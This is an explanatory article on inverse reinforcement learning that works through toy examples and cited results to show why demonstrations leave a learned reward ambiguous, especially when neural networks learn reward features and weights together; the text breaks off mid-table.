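# Learning reward features and reward weights together: why flexible reward models leave the true reward ambiguous

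## What does it mean to infer a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores how desirable each state of the world, or each state and action, is, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed IRL as the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This is useful because people who do a task well often cannot write down the reward for it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that they can drive competently but doubt they could specify a reward function for driving well.

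*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from household robotics. A person wants a robot arm to keep a cup away from a laptop, in case the cup spills, and shows it how by guiding the arm around the laptop. The recording of that movement, a sequence of states and actions, is a demonstration. The robot could infer from it that the person wants the cup kept away from the laptop. But the person also happened to keep the cup upright and move it along a curved path, so the robot could equally conclude that people like upright cups or curved paths. These explanations all fit the demonstration, but they lead to different behaviour in new situations. A robot that has learned to value curves will swing wide across an empty table, while one that has learned only to keep the cup upright may carry it over the laptop.

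### Why infer a reward instead of copying the actions

In this literature, an environment is everything about a task except its goal: the states the world can be in, the actions available, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much. Adding a reward function to the environment makes it a complete decision problem, in which the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. IRL is the problem of inferring the reward function from the environment and some demonstrations.

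The obvious alternative to inferring a reward is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to do in each state what the demonstrator did. It can work well close to the demonstrations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate its weakness with a robot learning to drive across a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, but this doesn't tell it what to do at a junction the expert never visited. A robot that learns the expert's preference for faster roads with fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets absent from the data. Small mistakes make cloning less reliable still, because each one takes the robot further from the states for which it has examples. Abbeel and Ng point out that replaying an expert's path would not work at all on a highway, because the traffic is different every time.

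Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the economic and machine-learning versions of the problem and cite a study of the Danish car market. Denmark had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data were little help in predicting how people would behave under a lower tax. Researchers estimated preferences from choices made under the high tax, then computed what those preferences implied under other rates. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, whose developers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

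All of this assumes that the inferred reward is right, or close enough in the situations that matter. Rawat and Rust warn that if a self-driving car learns from city traffic and its reward is misidentified, it may do well in the city and fail in the countryside. People are wary of copying behaviour because it can fail in the same way.

### Features, weights and feature counts

A reward function over every possible state is an enormous object. Classical IRL shrinks it by assuming that desirability depends on a few measurable aspects of the state, the features. For the cup, these might be the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the cup. For driving, Abbeel and Ng suggest whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. Each feature has a weight, a number for how much it counts, and the reward is the weighted sum:

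r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of the k feature values in state s, and w is the list of their weights. A negative weight marks a feature to avoid.

Because the sum is linear, the reward for a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, depends only on its feature totals. If Φ(τ) is the sum of the feature values along τ, the trajectory's reward is w·Φ(τ). A policy π's expected feature counts, μ(π), are the average of these totals over all the trajectories it might produce, with later steps discounted. The policy's value is then w·μ(π). For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and described each route by 22 numbers, including the miles driven on interstates and local roads, the miles driven at high and low speed, and the number of left turns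 and hard left turns.

If a learned policy has the same expected feature counts μ as the demonstrator, its expected return w·μ equals the demonstrator's for any weights w. The policy therefore does as well as the demonstrator under the true weights, even if nobody knows them. Gleave and Toyer (2022) set out this argument in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Abbeel and Ng based an algorithm on the same argument and proved that its performance comes close to the expert's, although it may never recover the expert's reward.

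The guarantee depends on the true reward being a weighted sum of the features, though. If this is only approximately true, Abbeel and Ng show that performance can fall by an amount proportional to the largest error the features leave. The guarantee also covers only the environment in which the counts match. In a different environment, the robot has to plan again from its weights, so which weights it has matters a good deal.

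### From imperfect demonstrations to weights

Nobody guiding a robot arm traces the perfect path, so a learner needs some account of how wants turn into imperfect behaviour. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, the assumption that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(τ | w) = exp(β w·Φ(τ)) / Z(w)

Dividing by Z(w), the sum of exp(β w·Φ) over every trajectory the person could have chosen, makes the probabilities add up to one. β sets how closely choices follow the reward. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always picks the trajectory with the highest reward. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight, so Bobu and colleagues fix β at 1 when learning from demonstrations.

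Ziebart and colleagues derived this formula in a different way, from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the demonstrated feature counts, and some of them favour one path over another without any basis in the features. The principle selects the most spread-out distribution that matches the counts, which has the exponential form. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The derivation is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. Rawat and Rust explain that when outcomes are random, the original measure of entropy mixed the environment's randomness with the person's and so favoured risk; a later version, causal entropy, counts only the randomness of the policy.

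Learning then means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. For n demonstrations τ₁, …, τₙ, the log-likelihood is

L(w) = Σᵢ w·Φ(τᵢ) − n log Z(w)

The first term grows when the demonstrated paths earn more reward. The second subtracts a charge for making everything else more rewarding too. The gradient of L, the direction in which to move the weights so that L rises fastest, has a simple form. Per demonstration, it is

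∇L = (average Φ over the demonstrations) − (expected Φ under P(τ | w))

or the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts that the current reward predicts. If the person spends less time above the laptop than the current weights predict, the weight on that feature goes down. When the predictions agree with the demonstrations on every feature the gradient is zero, and learning stops. The awkward part is Z(w), which for a real arm covers a continuum of trajectories. Bobu and colleagues approximate it by sampling trajectories that score well under the current reward.

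A toy version of the cup task, with invented numbers, shows how a single demonstration changes the weights. Suppose the arm can go straight across the laptop or around it, with the cup upright or tilted, which makes four paths. Going straight means 2 seconds above the laptop and no bends, while going around means 0 seconds and one bend. On the tilted paths, the cup is tilted for 2 seconds. The person goes around with the cup upright. With every weight at zero, the model predicts the average of the four paths, which is 1 second above the laptop, 1 second of tilt and half a bend. The demonstration has no time above the laptop, no tilt and one bend. The first gradient step therefore lowers the weights on the laptop and tilt and raises the weight on bends, which strengthens all three explanations of the person's behaviour at once.

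### Who supplies the features

In the toy task, someone had already chosen laptops, tilt and bends as the features. The researchers in the taxi study also chose the road features themselves and used the demonstrations only to learn the weights. The data came from 25 drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted routes for the rest that shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the routes drivers took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The model had only a couple of dozen weights to learn, but road maps already include features such as speed limits and lane counts. Kitchens don't come with a similar list of features, and Bobu and colleagues argue that for most real tasks it is impossible to list in advance every feature that might matter.

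Deep IRL replaces the list of features with a neural network that computes the reward from the raw state, the full unprocessed description of the situation, including the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects around it. The likelihood is the same, but its gradient now adjusts every parameter of the network, so training shapes the features and their combination together. Such a network is an expressive function approximator, a model that can represent a very wide range of functions. Bobu and colleagues see this as a problem because "many such functions can induce policies that explain the demonstrations." In the toy task, a network could reward bends, distance from the table's left edge, height above the laptop's hinge, or any blend of these that favours the demonstrated path. Bobu and colleagues say that people give demonstrations to teach the reward, not the features themselves,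 so it is hard for a network to learn the right features from them.

Bobu and colleagues' own proposal keeps the neural network but has the person teach the features one at a time before demonstrating the task. To teach distance from the laptop, the person starts with the arm directly above it and moves outwards until they are comfortable, then repeats this a few times in different directions. A network learns a feature that falls steadily along each of these movements. Once the features are learned, the person demonstrates the task, and the gradient above is used to set the weights. Bobu and colleagues argue that a robot that already had the laptop feature could quickly tell from one demonstration what the person wanted, and they went on to test the approach on a robot arm. The approach requires more of the person, who has to know which features matter and be able to demonstrate them. They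 also acknowledge that any finite set of features restricts the rewards a robot can learn, however flexibly it combines them.

They ask how a robot that extracts features and learns their combination at the same time can tell the true reward from all the other functions that explain the demonstrations. They answer that deep IRL needs a very large amount of data that is also diverse enough to identify the true reward. The amount and diversity of the data address different kinds of uncertainty.

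### Error that shrinks and ambiguity that does not

More data of the same kind reduces estimation error. If the person in the four-path example tilted the cup in 10 of 100 demonstrations, the observed odds of tilting would be 10 to 90. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the odds of tilting are exp(2 × the tilt weight) to 1, so the estimated weight would be about −1.1, with a standard error of roughly 0.17. Ten thousand demonstrations in the same proportions would reduce the standard error to about 0.017.

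Abbeel and Ng prove a general result of this sort for performance. With k features, their algorithm comes within ε of the expert's expected return, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations is at least

(2k / (ε(1−γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

For ten features, a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible return and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem's guarantee holds with about 12,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure, so many tasks will need far fewer. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number. The theorem guarantees a policy about as good as the expert's, but not that the learned weights will approach the expert's weights, however many demonstrations are provided.

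Rawat and Rust describe the identification problem as one of inversion, asking whether only one set of preferences and beliefs could produce a given policy. Suppose the learner knows the environment and the discount factor, and has seen enough behaviour to know the policy exactly. The reward is identifiable if only one reward function remains possible, apart from specified harmless changes such as adding a constant. Otherwise it is non-identifiable, and more behaviour of the same kind will not help because the learner already knows the policy.

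The toy task has this problem as well. Say the person goes around the laptop in 95 of the 100 demonstrations. These odds of 19 to 1 determine only one quantity, the weight on bends minus twice the weight on time above the laptop, which is about 2.94. The demonstrations fit someone who dislikes having the cup above the laptop (a weight of −1.47 per second) and has no opinion about bends. They fit equally well someone who enjoys bends (a weight of 2.94) and doesn't care about the laptop, or any mixture in between. More demonstrations at this table would make the estimate of 2.94 more precise but wouldn't show how to divide it between the two weights, because the paths that bend are exactly the paths that avoid the laptop.

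If we move the laptop aside so that the straight path no longer crosses it, the person who was avoiding the laptop has no reason to go around, and the model predicts that they will take the curved path only half the time. The person who prefers curved paths still takes it 95 times in 100. A few dozen demonstrations with the laptop in its new position would probably be enough to tell these two people apart, which even a million in the old position could not do.

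Rearranging the furniture does not resolve every ambiguity. Ziebart and colleagues point out that if the learner assumes a perfect demonstrator, weights of zero explain any behaviour in any room, since every path is then equally good. The Boltzmann model rules out zero weights, because with zero reward it predicts that people choose paths at random, and they do not. But it cannot rule out every wrong reward function, because the ratio between the probabilities of two paths depends only on the difference between their total rewards. Two reward functions that give the same differences for every pair of paths from the same starting point make identical predictions about the demonstrations, even if they assign different rewards to individual states along the way.

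## Which rewards can behaviour in one environment never tell apart?

If a demonstrator never makes mistakes, a constant reward explains anything they do, just as weights of zero do. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and these always include constant rewards.

For rewards that depend only on the state, their condition is a set of linear inequalities. Let r be the list of rewards, one per state, let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and let P_a be the same table for someone who always takes action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

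(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r lists the value of each state, which is the discounted reward a person collects by following the policy from that state onward. The inequality therefore requires that the next state's value under the policy's action be, on average, at least as high as under any other action.

Suppose a world has two places, L and R, and two actions, stay and move, with a discount factor of 0.5. A person in this world always heads for L and stays there. The value of L is then 2r(L), the value of R is r(R) + r(L), and the inequality reduces to r(L) ≥ r(R). Even unlimited observation of this person reveals only that L is at least as good as R. Rewards for L and R of 1 and 0, 1,000 and 0, or 3 and 3 all fit the behaviour.

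Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the ambiguity to three sources. The first is the constant reward. The second is that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount everywhere, leaves the preferences unchanged, so (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent rewards over four states. They call these two sources "representational" and regard them as superficial. The third, which they call "experimental", is that two rewards expressing different preferences can make the same behaviour optimal in a given environment. The learner can reduce this third kind of ambiguity by watching the same person in other environments.

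But the learner can't rule out the constant reward, however many environments it tries. An indifferent person may do anything, including act exactly like someone with strong preferences, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would misjudge the person with preferences. Amin and Singh settle for a definition of success that lets the algorithm give any answer when the person is indifferent.

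### One reward for every value function

Some of this ambiguity depends on the assumption that the person never makes a mistake. Under the causal-entropy model, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. The size of the bonus is set by a number λ, which corresponds to 1/β in the Boltzmann model. Under both models, a constant reward fits only a person who chooses at random. If λ is known, behaviour can also distinguish rewards that differ only in scale, because doubling the reward makes the person choose the better action more consistently.

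A great deal remains open even so, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much. They write f(s, a) for a reward that may depend on the action as well as the state. Three equations describe the person's behaviour:

Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over the states the action might lead to. V(s) is the value of being in state s, including the bonus for randomness, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there. Q is the sum of what the action earns now and what the person expects to earn later because of where it leads, and the policy depends only on this sum.

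Taking the logarithm of the last equation and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the other quantities. The theorem of Cao and colleagues is that the rearranged formula works for any value function one cares to write down. Fix a policy π that gives every action some probability, and choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then there is exactly one reward,

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s)

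for which π is the person's best policy and v is its value function.

It is easy to see that a reward with value function v must have this form. The part that needs proof is that v can be arbitrary: if we invent v and build f from it, the value function that f really produces might turn out to be something else. Call the real one V, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ be the discrepancy. Substituting f into the equation for V gives

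exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γ E[g(s′)])

At the state where g takes its largest value, G, the right-hand side is an average of terms that are each at most exp(γG), so G ≤ γG. Since γ is less than 1, G cannot be positive. The same argument at the state where g is smallest shows that g cannot be negative anywhere. So g is zero everywhere, and V is the v we started with.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk unknown numbers. The policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers in each state, because the probabilities add up to one, which makes n(k − 1) in all. That leaves n numbers free, the values v(s), one for each state. On a grid of 100 squares with five actions, a learner who knows the policy perfectly has 400 equations for 500 unknowns. Only one of the 100 free numbers is harmless, since raising v by the same amount everywhere only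 adds a constant to the reward.

Setting v to zero everywhere is always allowed, and the reward then becomes λ log π(a|s), λ times the log of the demonstrator's action probability. An action gets a high reward because the demonstrator often took it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that fitting rewards of this form with a standard IRL objective is equivalent to fitting the policy by maximum likelihood, which is behaviour cloning. So one of the rewards that fits any set of demonstrations perfectly holds no more information than a copy of the behaviour, and the demonstrations provide no evidence against it.

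### Two rewards with the same behaviour

In the world of L and R, suppose the person is equally likely to stay or move, wherever they are. The logarithm of each action's probability is then −0.693. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.5 as before. The reward is the same everywhere if v = 0 at both places, but it varies if v(L) = 1 and v(R) = 0.

| | Flat reward | Uneven reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at L | −0.693 | −0.193 |
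| Move from L to R | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| Stay at R | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Move from R to L | −0.693 | −1.193 |

The flat reward produces a person who chooses at random. For the uneven reward, each action is worth its entry plus half the value of the next place. At L, staying is worth −0.193 + 0.5 = 0.307 and moving is worth 0.307 + 0 = 0.307. At R, staying is worth −0.693 + 0 = −0.693 and moving is worth −1.193 + 0.5 = −0.693. The two actions tie in both places, so this person also chooses at random. The values are also correct, since log(2 × exp(0.307)) is 1 at L and log(2 × exp(−0.693)) is 0 at R.

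One of these people is indifferent to everything. The other values being at L, but gets a reward for leaving it and a penalty for coming back, which together exactly cancel the advantage of being there. Even years of data on their behaviour would not show an observer which is which.

### Potential shaping

The two rewards differ by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Potential shaping adds γψ(s′) − ψ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′, where ψ, the potential, can be any function of the state. Over a whole trajectory, the γψ(s′) that the person gains on one step cancels the ψ(s′) they lose on the next, once discounting is applied, leaving only −ψ of the starting state. The person cannot affect that amount, so shaping leaves their choices unchanged.

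The uneven reward is the flat reward with ψ = −v. If a person starts at L, the extra reward adds up to 1 whatever they do. Staying at L forever gives 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which sums to 1. Moving to R and staying there gives 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Moving back and forth between L and R gives 1 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.0625 + 0.0625 and so on, which also sums to 1.

Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that, for a noisy demonstrator in a known environment, the only ambiguity is shaping averaged over the possible next states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved a version of it in 2002. In their model, people always choose the best option, but their choices look random because their tastes receive small private shocks. Kang shows that, with suitably distributed shocks, this model and the entropy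 model predict the same behaviour, so data on behaviour cannot distinguish them. A perfect demonstrator leaves more ambiguity than shaping alone, as in the earlier example of the person who always headed for L.

In an unchanged environment the ambiguity may do no harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) proves that all the rewards consistent with a noisy demonstrator's policy rank every policy in that environment in the same order, so a robot that plans with any of them will do as well as it would with the true reward. If a perfect demonstrator shows every optimal action in every state, the rewards that fit agree on which policies are best but can rank the others differently. This may matter for a robot whose planner finds only a fairly good policy. If the demonstrator shows only some of the optimal actions, the rewards may not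 even agree on the best policies. For example, rewards of 1 and 0 fit the person who always heads for L, and so do rewards of 3 and 3, but with 3 and 3 every policy is best. Skalse adds that the guarantee for noisy demonstrators requires people to follow the assumed model of noise, which they do not, and the environment to stay the same.

### When the environment changes

The two rewards predict the same behaviour in the original environment but different behaviour if moving stops working at L. Suppose a door jams there, so that both actions leave the person where they are. The future is then the same whichever action they choose, and only the immediate reward can affect the choice. The person with the flat reward still tries to move 50 per cent of the time. For the person with the uneven reward, trying to move gives a reward of 0.307 and staying gives −0.193. The difference of 0.5 gives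 odds of exp(0.5), or about 1.65 to 1, so this person tries to move 62 per cent of the time.

The two people also behave differently if the door doesn't jam but both become more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9. The person with the flat reward still chooses at random, while the one with the uneven reward now takes whichever action leads to L about 60 per cent of the time.

This seems to conflict with Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, and that apart from changes of scale no other change is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. But their shaping term depends on where the action actually leads, whereas the table above attaches the reward to the action itself, so moving is still rewarded with 0.307 even when the move fails. If we attach the uneven reward to outcomes instead, the reward is −0.693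 + v(s) − 0.5v(s′). A failed move from L to L then gets −0.193, the same as staying, and the person is back to 50 per cent. We can't tell from the demonstrations recorded before the door jammed whether the person cares about the attempt or the result.

Attaching rewards to outcomes also creates a problem. Nobody had ever tried to move from L and ended up at L, so the old data can't determine the reward for that transition. Rewards of 5 and −5 both fit everything the learner has seen, but the person will try the door more than 99 per cent of the time if the reward is 5 and less than 1 per cent of the time if it is −5.

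The same thing happens with outcomes that do occur. Suppose moving succeeds nine times in ten. Behaviour then depends only on the average reward of trying, which is 0.9 times the reward for success plus 0.1 times the reward for failure. A person who gets 0 either way behaves like one who gets 1 for success and −9 for failure. If the door deteriorates until it works half the time, the first person still averages 0, but the second averages −4 and will mostly stop trying.

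Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For any true reward, and any old and new environments with the same states and actions, some reward fits the behaviour in the old environment perfectly and has whatever average rewards we choose in the new one, for every state and action whose consequences differ between the two. Each such state and action gives two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. The equations always have a solution because two different lists of probabilities that each sum to one are linearly independent. Skalse and colleagues point out that the same holds for anything a learner could compute from the values Q, including the policies that IRL algorithms usually assume, so a better algorithm would not remove the ambiguity.

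This is a worst case. It proves that a terrible reward exists among those that fit, but not that a learning algorithm would pick it. It also relies on allowing the reward to depend on the outcome as well as the action. If we rule that out, only shaping remains, but shaping alone moved the prediction from 50 to 62 per cent when the door jammed.

Economists usually remove the remaining freedom by fixing the reward of one action, the anchor, in each state. Kang gives Magnac and Thesmar's proof that this determines all the other rewards. In Kang's example, which is about when to replace a bus engine, replacement is the anchor, and its cost is specified in the model rather than estimated from the data. Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", since it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That seems too generous if we want to predict behaviour in a changed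 environment. Suppose we set the reward for staying to 0 at both L and R. The formula then gives moving a reward of 0 too, and we predict that the person will try the jammed door half the time. If their true reward was the uneven one, we are wrong by 12 percentage points. An anchor is safe to rely on when somebody knows what the action is worth, as a bus company may know the price of an engine.

### Places the demonstrator never goes

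The results so far assume that the learner sees what the person does in every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour drop that assumption and also allow continuous states and actions, such as the joint angles of a robot arm. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, they prove that two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus a change that the demonstrator has zero probability of encountering. If our small world had a cellar with no way in, the reward there could be anything, and the learner would find this out only when someone opened a door to it.

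A noisy demonstrator eventually tries every action, so the only states they never visit are those they cannot reach. A perfect demonstrator also avoids states that aren't worth visiting, which leaves many more unvisited. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in those states can take any values that don't make visiting worthwhile. For example, someone who never carries a cup above a laptop might put the harm at 10 or at 10 million.

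The frequency of the noisy demonstrator's mistakes would in principle settle this, because it depends on how much reward each mistake loses, but the mistakes may be too rare to observe. If going around the laptop is worth 10 units more than going straight across, and λ is 1, the person takes the detour about 22,000 times for every time they go straight. A hundred demonstrations will almost certainly contain no mistakes, and they would look the same if the difference were 20.

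### What other kinds of data leave open

Demonstrations are only one way to learn what people want. Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward when the learner has unlimited data from one environment. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the outcome.

| What the learner knows | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
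| The policy of a noisy demonstrator | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its outcomes |
| The exact total reward of each whole trajectory | Shaping with zero potential at the starting states, and rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons between whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards of unreachable transitions |
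| Error-free comparisons between whole trajectories | At least everything that noisy comparisons leave open, and the scale of the reward |
| Noisy comparisons between fragments of trajectories | Rewards of impossible transitions only |

Comparisons can reveal something that demonstrations cannot, because a demonstrator doesn't choose the starting state. Suppose the two people from the earlier example are asked whether they would rather spend for ever at L or at R. The person with the flat reward values both at −1.386 and answers at random. The person with the uneven reward values L at −0.386 and R at −1.386. That difference of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, so this person picks L 73 per cent of the time. Watching the two people move about would not reveal this difference, however long we watched. If every comparison starts from the same state, this advantage disappears, and shaping can again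 change the potential at every other state without being detected.

Comparisons between fragments are even more informative. Suppose a learner can ask whether a person prefers a single transition to nothing happening. If the person says yes with probability p, the reward of that transition is (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)). In theory, this identifies the reward of every possible transition, with no remaining ambiguity from shaping. The question would be harder to ask a real person, who would have to judge one small movement of a robot arm without thinking about where it leads.

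If a person's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula, their noisy choices reveal more about their reward than perfect choices would. Perfect choices show only which of two options the person prefers, while the frequency of mistakes also shows how strong the preference is. For example, if someone picks the better option 73 per cent of the time in one comparison and 95 per cent in another, the difference in reward between the two options is about three times as large in the second. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise carry no such information, and that human demonstrations are rarely either optimal or Boltzmann-rational. A learner that assumes the formula would still produce a definite estimate of the difference in reward, but that estimate could be wrong.

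Combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity when each rules out some rewards that the other doesn't. Skalse and colleagues also prove this, but they observe that within a single environment most kinds of data leave much the same ambiguity. They expect observing people in several environments to reduce it more.

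## Why does learning the features as well widen the ambiguity?

So far the reward could be any list of numbers, one for each action in each state. Specifying the features in advance shortens this list, often so much that only one reward fits. Bobu and colleagues argue that a flexible network loses this advantage when it learns the features and the weights together. First, the class of possible rewards becomes larger. Second, when aspects of the world varied together in the demonstrations, many more rival explanations fit. Third, the same reward can be divided into features and weights in endless ways. The first two problems can lead a robot to predict the wrong behaviour. The third doesn't affect its predictions, but it prevents anyone from reading a person's priorities off the learned weights.

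### How given features narrow the choice

With n states and k actions, a reward is a list of nk numbers, and so is a feature. If the reward is a weighted sum of d given features, the possible rewards form a d-dimensional space, F, as long as no feature is a weighted sum of the others. Two rewards produce the same noisy behaviour only if they differ by shaping, and the shaping terms form an n-dimensional space. So two rewards in F can fit the same person's behaviour only if their difference lies in both spaces. If the spaces meet only at zero, just one set of weights fits. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It shows that the rewards still possible once the features are given are those that would fit without the features and also lie in F.

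Whether the two spaces meet anywhere else is mostly a question of room. In ordinary three-dimensional space, two planes through the same point must share at least a line, but a plane and a line usually share only the point. In the same way, F and the shaping space meet only at zero for almost any choice of features if d + n is at most nk. If d + n is larger, they must share at least d + n − nk dimensions. On the grid of 100 squares with five actions, a reward has 500 numbers and the policy supplies 400. Typical sets of features then leave the following:

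| Given features | Dimensions of the reward left open | Numbers in the policy left over as a check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 390 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 450 | 50 | 0 |
| 500 | 100 | 0 |

Fitting ten weights takes only ten of the 400 numbers, which leaves 390 for checking whether the features are wrong. With 500 features, F contains every reward, so the reward is ambiguous again along all 100 dimensions of the shaping space.

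In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) likewise observe that a reward is easier to identify when it can use fewer features. Their test for two demonstrators who share a reward but act in different environments combines the transition probabilities, discount factors and features into one matrix with 2n + d columns. If all the columns are independent, the demonstrators' policies determine the reward exactly. If some weighted sum of the features is the same everywhere, at most 2n + d − 1 columns can be independent, and the policies determine the reward only up to a constant.

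Designers don't choose features at random, though, and a sensible feature can be one of the exceptions. Suppose a delivery robot has a progress feature, defined as the distance to the destination before a step minus γ times the distance after it. This feature is a shaping term, so a demonstrator whose weight on it is 0 will behave exactly like one whose weight is 1,000. No amount of data can therefore determine the weight, even if progress is the only feature.

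Rewards are commonly restricted to depend on the state but not on the action. In the world of L and R, this gives two fixed features, one that is 1 at L and 0 at R, and one that is the reverse. Take two such rewards that fit the same person, and let v be the difference between their value functions. The rewards then differ by v(L) − 0.5v(L) for staying at L and by v(L) − 0.5v(R) for moving to R. Since neither reward depends on the action, these two amounts must be equal, so v(L) = v(R). The rewards can therefore differ only by a constant.

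This rules out the uneven reward, which gave different amounts for staying and moving. A person who chooses at random must therefore be indifferent between the two places. If someone picks the action that leads to L 73 per cent of the time, wherever they are, the reward for being at L must be exactly 2 higher than for being at R.

The restriction doesn't always work this well. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the person can reach either one in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. They prove that when each action has only one possible outcome, a reward that depends only on the state is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. For example, suppose someone spends every morning at a gym or a café and every evening at a cinema or a library. The gym is linked to the café, and the cinema to the library, but no morning place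 is linked to an evening place. With γ = 0.5, we can add 1 to the reward of both morning places and subtract 2 from that of both evening places without changing any choice. The learner can therefore find out whether this person prefers the gym to the café, but not whether they prefer mornings to evenings.

Shehab and colleagues tested the effect of features on a grid of 25 squares. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and has 15 steps, and each move succeeds nine times in ten. On an open grid, the agent's behaviour already determined the reward up to a constant. This is possible because nothing follows the last step, so the way behaviour changes as the end approaches helps to separate immediate rewards from later ones. They then added a wall that forced the agent to travel up the left-hand column before it could go anywhere else. The rewards in that column could now change without affecting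 the policy.

They removed this ambiguity by assuming that the agent cared only about its distances from two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station. For three of the four placements they tried, only one reward remained. In the fourth, the landmarks were in opposite corners, so the two distances added up to 8 on every square and the reward was determined only up to an added constant. A reward based on these distances cannot make the left-hand column more valuable without changing the rest of the grid, so the features excluded the rewards that the wall had made possible.

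All of this depends on fixing the features before seeing the data. If the learner can choose them, F becomes the whole space and the ambiguity has n dimensions again. Limiting the number of learned features doesn't help when there is only one reward to explain, because a single feature can be the reward itself, with a weight of 1.

Rewards learned this way lead to the same behaviour in the demonstration environment, but they can lead to different behaviour if a door jams or the person becomes more patient.

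With networks, the ambiguity comes from having few demonstrations as well as from the size of the class. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to turn a description of each state into a reward. They point out that a sufficiently large network is a universal approximator, so it can come close to any reward over states. Because their network doesn't take the action as an input, it has 100 numbers to choose on the 100-square grid instead of 500. If all the squares are linked, a complete policy would determine those numbers up to a constant. But a robot that has watched someone carry a cup a few times is far from knowing the complete policy.

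### Aspects that vary together

Suppose the person carrying the cup chooses between two paths, each scored from 0 to 1 on closeness to the laptop (x₁) and tilt (x₂). One path scores (0.2, 0.2) and the other (0.8, 0.8). The person takes the low-scoring path about 92 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, all the rewards in this table fit that choice equally well. The entries give the probability of taking the path named first.

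| Reward | (0.2, 0.2) over (0.8, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.8) over (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) over (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4x₁ | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.5 |
| −4x₂ | 0.917 | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| −2x₁ − 2x₂ | 0.917 | 0.5 | 0.769 |
| −4x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)² | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.027 |

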